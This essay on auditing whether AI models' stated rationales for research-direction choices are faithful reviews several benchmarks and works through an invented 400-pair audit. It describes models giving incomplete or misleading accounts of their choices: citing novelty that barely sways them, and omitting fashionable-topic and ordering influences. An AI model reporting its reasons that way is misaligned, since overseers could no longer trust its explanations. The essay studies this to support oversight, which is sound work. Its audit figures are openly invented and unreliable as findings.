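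The researchers recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then testing the model for it directly. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time and with no false alarms, whether a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%. This assumes a limit on how abruptly the output can change. The test would take a lot of computation for a model that writes pages of reasoning each time, but it would answer the user's question, which an exact total might not.

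### Twenty short rationales for the same choice

A short rationale has to leave things out, and the writer has a lot of freedom in choosing what. Here are two rationales for A that the model could write, each with four considerations.

| Considerations named | Sum of those named | Sum of those left out |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, novelty, tractability, compute cost | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Novelty, team fit, uncrowded area, compute cost | +0.3 | +0.8 |

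Both rationales are true, support A, and mention its largest drawback, but one describes an important problem that the team can solve, and the other describes a neglected area that suits the team's skills. Any three of A's six advantages outweigh the compute cost, since even the weakest three add up to 0.8. The model could therefore write 20 different rationales of this form, and a reader who checked only that the reasons were true and supported the choice would accept all of them.

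The team can narrow the options by asking for every drawback the model can identify. If each rationale also had to mention the slow first result, the drawbacks would total 0.9, and only 13 of the 20 would still favour A.

Which rationale is better depends on what the team wants to know. Lewis illustrates this with his 1979 trip to Melbourne. If someone asks why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, the right answer is that Monash University invited him. He also likes places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains, but that would have been just as good a reason to visit the other cities.

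If the team asks why it should choose A rather than B, the rationale can leave out the features they share, as the table does. If it asks why it should start A now rather than wait a year, some of those shared features may be the most important part of the answer. If it asks why this team rather than another should take on A, the rationale that names team fit is better, because A would be important for any team.

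### Can any rationale be complete?

Lewis thinks that answers to why-questions are always partial, some more than others. That seems right for an open question such as "Why did the model choose A?", and it is the sound part of Zaman and Srivastava's argument that explanations compress. But Lewis doesn't think this excuses every omission. He says a partial explanation can be bad because it is false, contains too little, addresses the wrong part of the causal history, or buries the useful part in a jumble.

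The alternative is to treat completeness as relative to a question. Some questions have complete answers, such as "Professor Plum" in Lewis's example of a murder mystery. For the choice of A, the team could ask which of the eight considerations would change the chance of A by at least five percentage points if removed. The complete answer is all of them except the uncrowded area, so the original rationale gives four of the seven. If the team asks whether resemblance to past papers affected the choice, a truthful "no" would also be a complete answer.

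This approach risks making completeness too easy. A developer could defend a rationale that leaves out resemblance by claiming afterwards that the question was only about scientific merit. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about explanation in general. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) reports Wesley Salmon's objection that an account based entirely on the questioner's context and interests has no room for objective facts about what is relevant. Salmon suggested that Railton's ideal text could help.

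The two views are compatible if the reader chooses the question and the way the judge actually decided determines the answer. An open-ended list of influences may never be complete, but a team that asks about resemblance can get a complete answer. The model's opinion that resemblance is unimportant wouldn't change that answer. The team should write down its question before reading the rationale, so that a persuasive rationale doesn't influence the question.

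### How to report completeness

A tester can apply this in three steps.

1. State the question and the tolerance. For example, the team asks what made the model prefer A to B, and accepts omissions that together move the chance of A by no more than five percentage points from an even choice.
2. Report the unexplained remainder, which is the preference that is left once the stated reasons no longer favour either option.
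3. List what nobody tested.

The tester can measure how much of the model's preference the rationale leaves unexplained without knowing what it left out. They rewrite proposals A and B to match on every consideration the rationale names, swap their order in half of the runs, and count how often the model still chooses A. If the rationale explained the whole preference, the model would choose A about half the time.

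The rationale that names importance, novelty, tractability and compute cost leaves a remaining sum of +0.5, and the model would still choose A in 62% of runs. For the rationale that names novelty, team fit, the uncrowded area and compute cost, the model would still choose A in 69% of runs. Both rates are well outside the tolerance. About 130 runs give an 80% chance of detecting the 62% preference. Showing that a rationale is within the tolerance takes about 390 runs for a margin of five points either way.

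The measurement has weaknesses. Rewriting the proposals may change other considerations by accident, and if the considerations interact, the remainder may differ from that in the original case. Omissions can also cancel out, so a rationale that leaves out only resemblance and time to first result would score a perfect 50%. The tester should therefore separately check any factor the team has already decided it would discount.

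A report on the original rationale might then state that the rationale lists four considerations and that, when A and B were matched on all four, the model still chose A in 62% of 400 runs, above the 55% tolerance. It would add that nobody had tested resemblance separately, checked whether novelty counts only for tractable projects, or asked why the model gives so much weight to compute cost.

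## Testing rationales for AI choices of research direction

The choice between A and B is a made-up example, but AI systems already make similar choices. In an experiment Anthropic reported in 2026, AI agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models. Giving the agents human researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve their results. A team that lets a model pick its own research direction will want to know why the model picked it.

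Studies of how AI models choose research directions judge success by different standards, including expert preferences, the standing of the journal that published an idea, and the result of the finished experiment. *TastyBench* (2025) uses how quickly a paper gathers citations, though it says this measure is probably flawed. None of these standards measures faithfulness, because a model can choose badly and still report its reasons accurately. But the methods differ in what a rationale has to explain.

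### Matching the preferences of safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each in response to a question about a research need. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

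The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched these preferences 60% of the time. The other 18 models were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the preferences 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the match rate was 83%. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which may be too little to form a considered opinion. The benchmark is also small, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

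A list of considerations is a weak explanation of a research choice, because two people can name the same considerations and prefer different proposals. In 21% of the 129 disagreements the researchers discussed, the main cause was that the two researchers valued or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently.

Each model wrote a paragraph of 80 to 120 words before giving its answer, and two of the analyses come close to testing whether these paragraphs are faithful. One concerns the question that prompted each proposal. The instructions told both the models and the human raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered this question. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, five models' paragraphs still relied mainly on this criterion in 42% of cases, compared with 5% for pairs that answered different questions. When Baig and colleagues hid the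 question, the five models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose from about 29% to 47%.

The models openly gave a reason that their instructions discouraged, and removing it changed some of their choices, which is some evidence that the paragraphs were faithful. But the researchers compared only averages. A test of faithfulness would check whether the choices that changed were the ones whose paragraphs had relied on the question, and 18 pairs are too few to do that well.

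The other analysis is similar to policy capturing but simpler. The researchers asked five models, in separate queries, which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. They then correlated the answers with the models' own choices and with the human researchers' choices.

| Attribute, as rated by the model | Correlation with the model's choices | Correlation with the researchers' choices |
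|---|---|---|
| Importance | +0.56 to +0.83 | +0.07 to +0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to +0.12 | +0.36 to +0.51 |

If one of these models named novelty as its main reason, a reader should be suspicious, because even the model's own ratings of novelty were only weakly related to its choices. But the table can't settle whether the explanation is faithful, because it treats each attribute separately. The figures for tractability are probably negative because ambitious proposals are harder to finish, since a model is unlikely to prefer a project for its difficulty. A similar overlap between novelty and another attribute could hide a real effect of novelty. The high figures for importance are also ambiguous, because a model may rate a proposal as important because it already prefers it.

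### Predicting the journal without giving reasons

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to judge ideas without writing any reasons. They reduced published articles from eight social sciences to short pitches that left out the results, the authors and the journal. The models learned to output a single label for the journal's standing: exceptional, strong, fair or limited.

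The most detailed results are for management, where the researchers tested 120 pitches, 30 from each tier.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading models from March 2026 | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing | 40.3% |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Best model trained directly on the labels | 59.2% |

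The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and the majority figure excludes 31 pitches with tied votes. Even so, the best trained model, with only 4 billion parameters, was clearly better at this task.

The trained models also assign a probability to each label. Across the eight fields, the 10% of labels with the highest probabilities were right 94.6% of the time on average. These probabilities help an editor decide when to trust a label, but they don't explain why the model chose it.

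If the editor asks for a reason, the answer could be an argument that the idea is good, a description of why leading journals publish ideas of that kind, or an account of what in the pitch made the model output "exceptional". Only the last would explain the model's judgment. A persuasive argument for the idea could be correct and still have nothing to do with why the model gave that label. To check an account of the last kind, a tester could edit the features it names in the pitch and see whether the label changes.

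Topic is one feature worth testing. Gong and colleagues' list of sociology journals includes some on tourism and hospitality, and their lowest tier includes journals that fit poorly within a field. A model could learn that pitches about tourism rarely come from top sociology journals. Gong and colleagues argue that untrained models would score above chance if surface cues were enough, but an untrained model hasn't learned which topics go with which tier, so its failure doesn't rule out this shortcut. Their checks without the poorly fitting journals are a better safeguard.

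Trained models can also rely on different parts of the same pitch. When the researchers cut the management pitches to two or three sentences, a trained GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. If both models gave the same label and explained it by the core research question, the explanation might therefore be roughly right for the larger model and wrong for the smaller one.

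### Does taste resist being written down?

Gong and colleagues regard taste as tacit knowledge that a field's publication record contains but no reviewer can fully state. As evidence, they cite the weak result of the model that reasoned in writing. GPT-5.5 also did slightly worse with extended reasoning than without it, at 31.2% against 32.3% across all eight fields.

The details of the training suggest a less sweeping conclusion. The reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for the correct tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier, and nothing if the written reasoning implied a different tier from the final label. Suppose the model believes that a pitch has a 40% chance of being exceptional, 35% of being strong and 25% of being fair. The average rewards are

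- for "exceptional": 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.505
- for "strong": 0.35 + 0.3 × (0.40 + 0.25) = 0.545

The reward favours "strong", but "exceptional" is the better answer on the benchmark, which gives credit only for the exact tier. The training also added hints based on the correct tier for pitches that the model usually got wrong. A model that has practised reasoning towards an answer it was given may not have learned to find the answer on its own. When the trained model's reasoning and label agreed, it was nearly as accurate as the directly trained models, but the pitches where they agreed may have been easier.

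Another result in the same paper suggests that models which reason in writing have more taste than their tier scores indicate. When picking the better of two management pitches, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time with no special training, while a trained GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time. Much of the larger gap on the four-tier task is probably because the untrained models don't know the field's boundaries between tiers. Six of the 11 leading models never rated any pitch "limited".

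The experiment therefore shows that this way of training a model to reason did worse than direct training, but not that the standards the models learned are impossible to describe. Writing out reasons before a judgment may make the judgment worse, and someone may still be able to describe accurately afterwards how it was made. For example, if the directly trained model mostly relied on topic, one sentence could describe how it decides.

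### Choosing which experiment to run

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested choices whose results arrive within a day. At each step of a machine-learning project, an AI agent at Meta proposed 15 candidate solutions but could run only one. A language model compared the candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament, reading their plans and code along with the scores of earlier attempts. A second version also ran small pilot experiments before choosing.

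Across 20 tasks, the agent's average score was 0.684 with random choices, 0.711 with reasoning alone and 0.729 with pilots, where 1 equals the best published result. Running every candidate and keeping the one that did best in validation gave 0.748, so reasoning alone achieved about 42% of the possible gain over random choices, and pilots achieved about 70%.

A tournament makes it harder to say what the rationale should cover. Choosing among 15 candidates takes 14 comparisons, but the winner is in at most four of them, so at least ten candidates are never compared with it directly. The reasoning from the final explains why the agent preferred the winner to one other candidate. To explain why the agent ran this candidate and not the other 14, a reader would need the reasoning from all 14 comparisons.

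In the version with pilots, an agent runs the experiments and submits a summary, and a language model then chooses a research direction using the summaries. If a summary leaves out a failed run, the choosing model can explain its decision faithfully and still mislead the team. A tester could alter one pilot result in a summary and see whether the choice and its rationale change accordingly.

### Choosing where a project should go next

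*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports a test closer to the choice between A and B. Each of its 80 questions gives a model a project's goal and results and asks which of two directions to pursue next. The project's own authors recommended one direction, and the other comes from a similar paper. Eight models answered each question with the directions in both orders, which gives three possible outcomes.

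| Outcome | Range across the eight models | Expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the authors' direction both times | 45.0–67.5% | 25% |
| Chooses the other direction both times (stable divergence) | 15.0–36.2% | 25% |
| Switches when the order changes (unstable choice) | 12.5–28.7% | 50% |

In a small pilot, people with no stake in the projects chose the authors' direction in 61% of their answers, so it isn't necessarily the better one. Many of the models' stable divergences seem to reflect shared preferences, since at least four models diverged on the same 24 questions. When the researchers reworded the prompts in four ways, about 67% to 80% of the divergences remained, and most of the others became unstable.

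If a model's choice of research direction changes when the options are reordered, the order or chance decided the outcome, and a rationale that mentions only the merits of the chosen direction leaves out what mattered most. If the choice stays the same, it probably reflects a preference about the content, and the rationale should be judged on whether it explains that preference.

In the published examples, the cited evidence can reveal little about that preference. One project had built a system that carries out research ideas. It succeeded more than 90% of the time overall, but less often on complex ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed to the high overall rate as a sign that execution worked well and recommended improving the training objective. GPT-OSS-120B pointed to the lower rate on complex ideas and recommended improving execution. Both cited real results from the project. A tester could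 check whether the 90% figure influenced Claude by changing it to 60% and seeing whether Claude then recommended improving execution instead.

Trehan and Chopra scored only the final choices, not the reasoning. Gong and colleagues' directly trained models produced no rationales to evaluate. The two analyses in *TASTE* are useful starting points, but neither checks rationales one choice at a time. A team that wants to rely on a model's rationales would therefore have to audit them itself.

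### An invented audit of 400 pairs

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether it can trust the rationales a model gives when comparing proposals. The numbers below are invented and separate from those for A and B.

1. The laboratory lists 12 considerations. Ten are ordinary reasons and two are possible cues, a fashionable topic and the name of a famous laboratory.
2. It collects 400 pairs of recent, unpublished proposals, with both proposals in a pair addressing the same need. Researchers who can't see the model's choices record which proposal is stronger on each consideration.
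3. The model compares every pair in both orders, each time in a new session, and writes a rationale. This gives 800 choices.
4. An analyst fits a weight to each consideration, plus one for being shown first.
5. In separate sessions, the model states how much each consideration counts, and the analyst converts the answers to the same scale. A second model records which considerations each rationale gives as reasons.

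In 161 of the 400 pairs, the model chooses a different proposal when the order is reversed. A model with the weights in the table below would switch in about 40% of pairs even if the order had no effect, because many of the choices are close. The direction of the switches is better evidence of an order effect. In 104 of the 161 pairs, the model picks whichever proposal comes first, and in the other 57 it picks whichever comes second. Chance alone would very rarely produce a split this uneven. Baig and colleagues made a similar comparison with real models and found that reversing the order changed Fable 5's stated probabilities by 4 points on average, no more than asking again in the same order did.

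| Consideration | Fitted weight | Stated weight | Rationales that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | +0.6 | +0.6 | 88% |
| Tractability | +0.4 | +0.4 | 64% |
| Clear measure of success | +0.3 | +0.3 | 41% |
| Fit with the team's skills | +0.2 | +0.2 | 22% |
| Novelty | +0.1 | +0.5 | 71% |
| Uncrowded area | 0.0 | +0.1 | 9% |
| Compute cost | −0.5 | −0.5 | 58% |
| Risk of failure | −0.3 | −0.2 | 35% |
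| Time to first result | −0.2 | −0.2 | 18% |
| Resemblance to past successful papers | +0.3 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Fashionable topic | +0.4 | 0.0 | 2% |
| Famous laboratory named | +0.1 | 0.0 | 1% |
| Shown first | +0.3 | Not asked | 0% |

The fitted and stated weights for the 12 considerations correlate strongly (0.81), but there are large gaps for novelty, resemblance and fashionable topics. The margin of error on each fitted weight is about ±0.2. It would be ±0.16 if the considerations varied independently, but they overlap in real proposals. Since the analyst makes 12 comparisons, a stricter threshold of about 0.29 is sensible. The gaps for novelty and fashionable topics easily exceed this threshold, and the gap for resemblance barely does.

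The laboratory then edits the proposals to test the two cues. In each pair, it gives one proposal a sentence that links the work to a fashionable topic and the other a neutral sentence of the same length. A second version swaps the sentences. The model's choice differs between the versions in 167 of the 400 pairs. In 115 of these, it chooses the proposal with the fashionable sentence both times, and in 52 it chooses the one with the neutral sentence. The net effect is 63 pairs, or 16 percentage points, about what a weight of 0.4 predicts.

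A similar swap of famous and obscure laboratory names gives an effect of 2 points, with a margin of about ±6. Prestige could still have some influence, because a weight of 0.1 would produce an effect of about 4 points, well within the margin.

Finally, the laboratory runs the model 11 times on each of 200 new edited pairs and asks a predictor to name the model's usual choice for each pair.

| Edited pairs | Accuracy without rationales | Accuracy with rationales | Simulatability gain |
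|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that differ in importance, tractability and compute cost | 70% | 82% | 0.40 |
| 100 in which one proposal is more novel and the other more fashionable | 50% | 31% | −0.38 |

The rationales help in the first set and mislead in the second, where the predictor learns from them that novelty counts but not that fashion does. Averaged over all 200 pairs, accuracy falls from 60% to 56.5%, but that average mostly reflects how many pairs of each kind the laboratory chose to write. In the first set, rationales that another model wrote for the same choices raise accuracy to 79%. With only 100 pairs, the laboratory can't distinguish this from the 82% reached with the model's own rationales, so much of the gain may come from reasons that any model would give.

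### Reading a mixed result

The results differ by factor, so a single verdict of faithful or unfaithful would be a mistake. The laboratory can rely on the rationales' account of importance, tractability and compute cost, because the fitted weights, stated weights and predictions all agree. The edits show that a fashionable topic also matters, but the model hardly ever mentions one, so the laboratory can't rely on the rationales to reveal that influence.

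Novelty needs another check before the laboratory concludes that the model gave a false reason. The researchers who rated the proposals may mean something different by novelty than the model does. If their ratings agreed with the model's only 60% of the time, a true weight of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.1 in the regression. The analyst can ask the model, in separate sessions, which proposal is more novel, and refit the weights using its answers. A model's ratings probably lean towards the proposals it prefers, which would make novelty look more influential than it is. If the weight still rises only to 0.15, that is good evidence that novelty had little effect, although 71% of the rationales cite it.

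Suppose that most edits that change resemblance also change other considerations. The laboratory then has only the regression to rely on, and the weight assigned to resemblance might belong to something missing from the list, such as the use of a well-tested method. The laboratory should therefore report resemblance as a suspected omission.

These findings can improve a decision even if the rationales are unchanged. Suppose the model prefers proposal E to proposal F in 70% of runs, with each proposal shown first in half of the runs, and E is on a fashionable topic. A 70% preference corresponds to a sum of about +0.85. Subtracting the 0.4 for fashion leaves +0.45, or a 61% preference, so E is still ahead. But if the model had preferred E in only 57% of runs, the same correction would reduce the preference to 47%, and F would be ahead.

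The correction assumes that fashion had its average influence in this case. The laboratory can test this directly by giving F the fashionable sentence and E the neutral one. If the influence was average, the preference for E should drop from 70% to about 51%, and 100 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the drop. For later decisions, it may be simpler to remove fashionable wording before the model reads the proposals.

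The audit takes about 4,600 choices, not counting the stated weights and the extra novelty ratings. This requires a manageable amount of compute for a model that answers in a paragraph, but a lot for one that runs pilot experiments before each choice.

### Why research proposals are harder to audit than loans

A tester can change the name or correct the grammar in a loan application without changing the income or debts. Few parts of a research proposal can be changed separately. Making a project cheaper may mean using a smaller model, which makes the result less important. Making it more novel may mean that no earlier work shows the method is feasible. Arcuschin and colleagues had to discard most of the factors proposed for hiring for this reason, and the share could well be higher for research.

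Lenders also make thousands of similar decisions, but a laboratory may choose only a few directions a year. To collect 400 pairs, it would have to use old proposals, other teams' proposals or model-written ones. The model may weigh these differently from the choices the laboratory faces. In *TASTE*, Fable 5 matched researchers on 69% of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions but on only 31% of those that answered the same question, when it could see the question. A team usually compares several ways of meeting one need, so an audit of unrelated proposals could mislead it. Old proposals are also a problem because the model may know from its training which ones succeeded.

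Research results also arrive slowly. A laboratory can still test whether an AI's explanation is faithful, but if the test reveals an influence such as resemblance to past papers, it is hard to decide what to do about it, because the laboratory can't soon find out whether projects like that succeed more often. A lender can check whether a factor predicts repayment by looking at the outcomes of thousands of loans.

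Short machine-learning tasks like those of Foster and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties. The choices recur many times, and a tester can run the rejected candidates as well as the chosen one. The tester could therefore compare the reasons a model gives with both what influenced its choice and what made the candidates succeed. The results of such an audit might not carry over to a two-year project, where importance and novelty matter more than the next test score.
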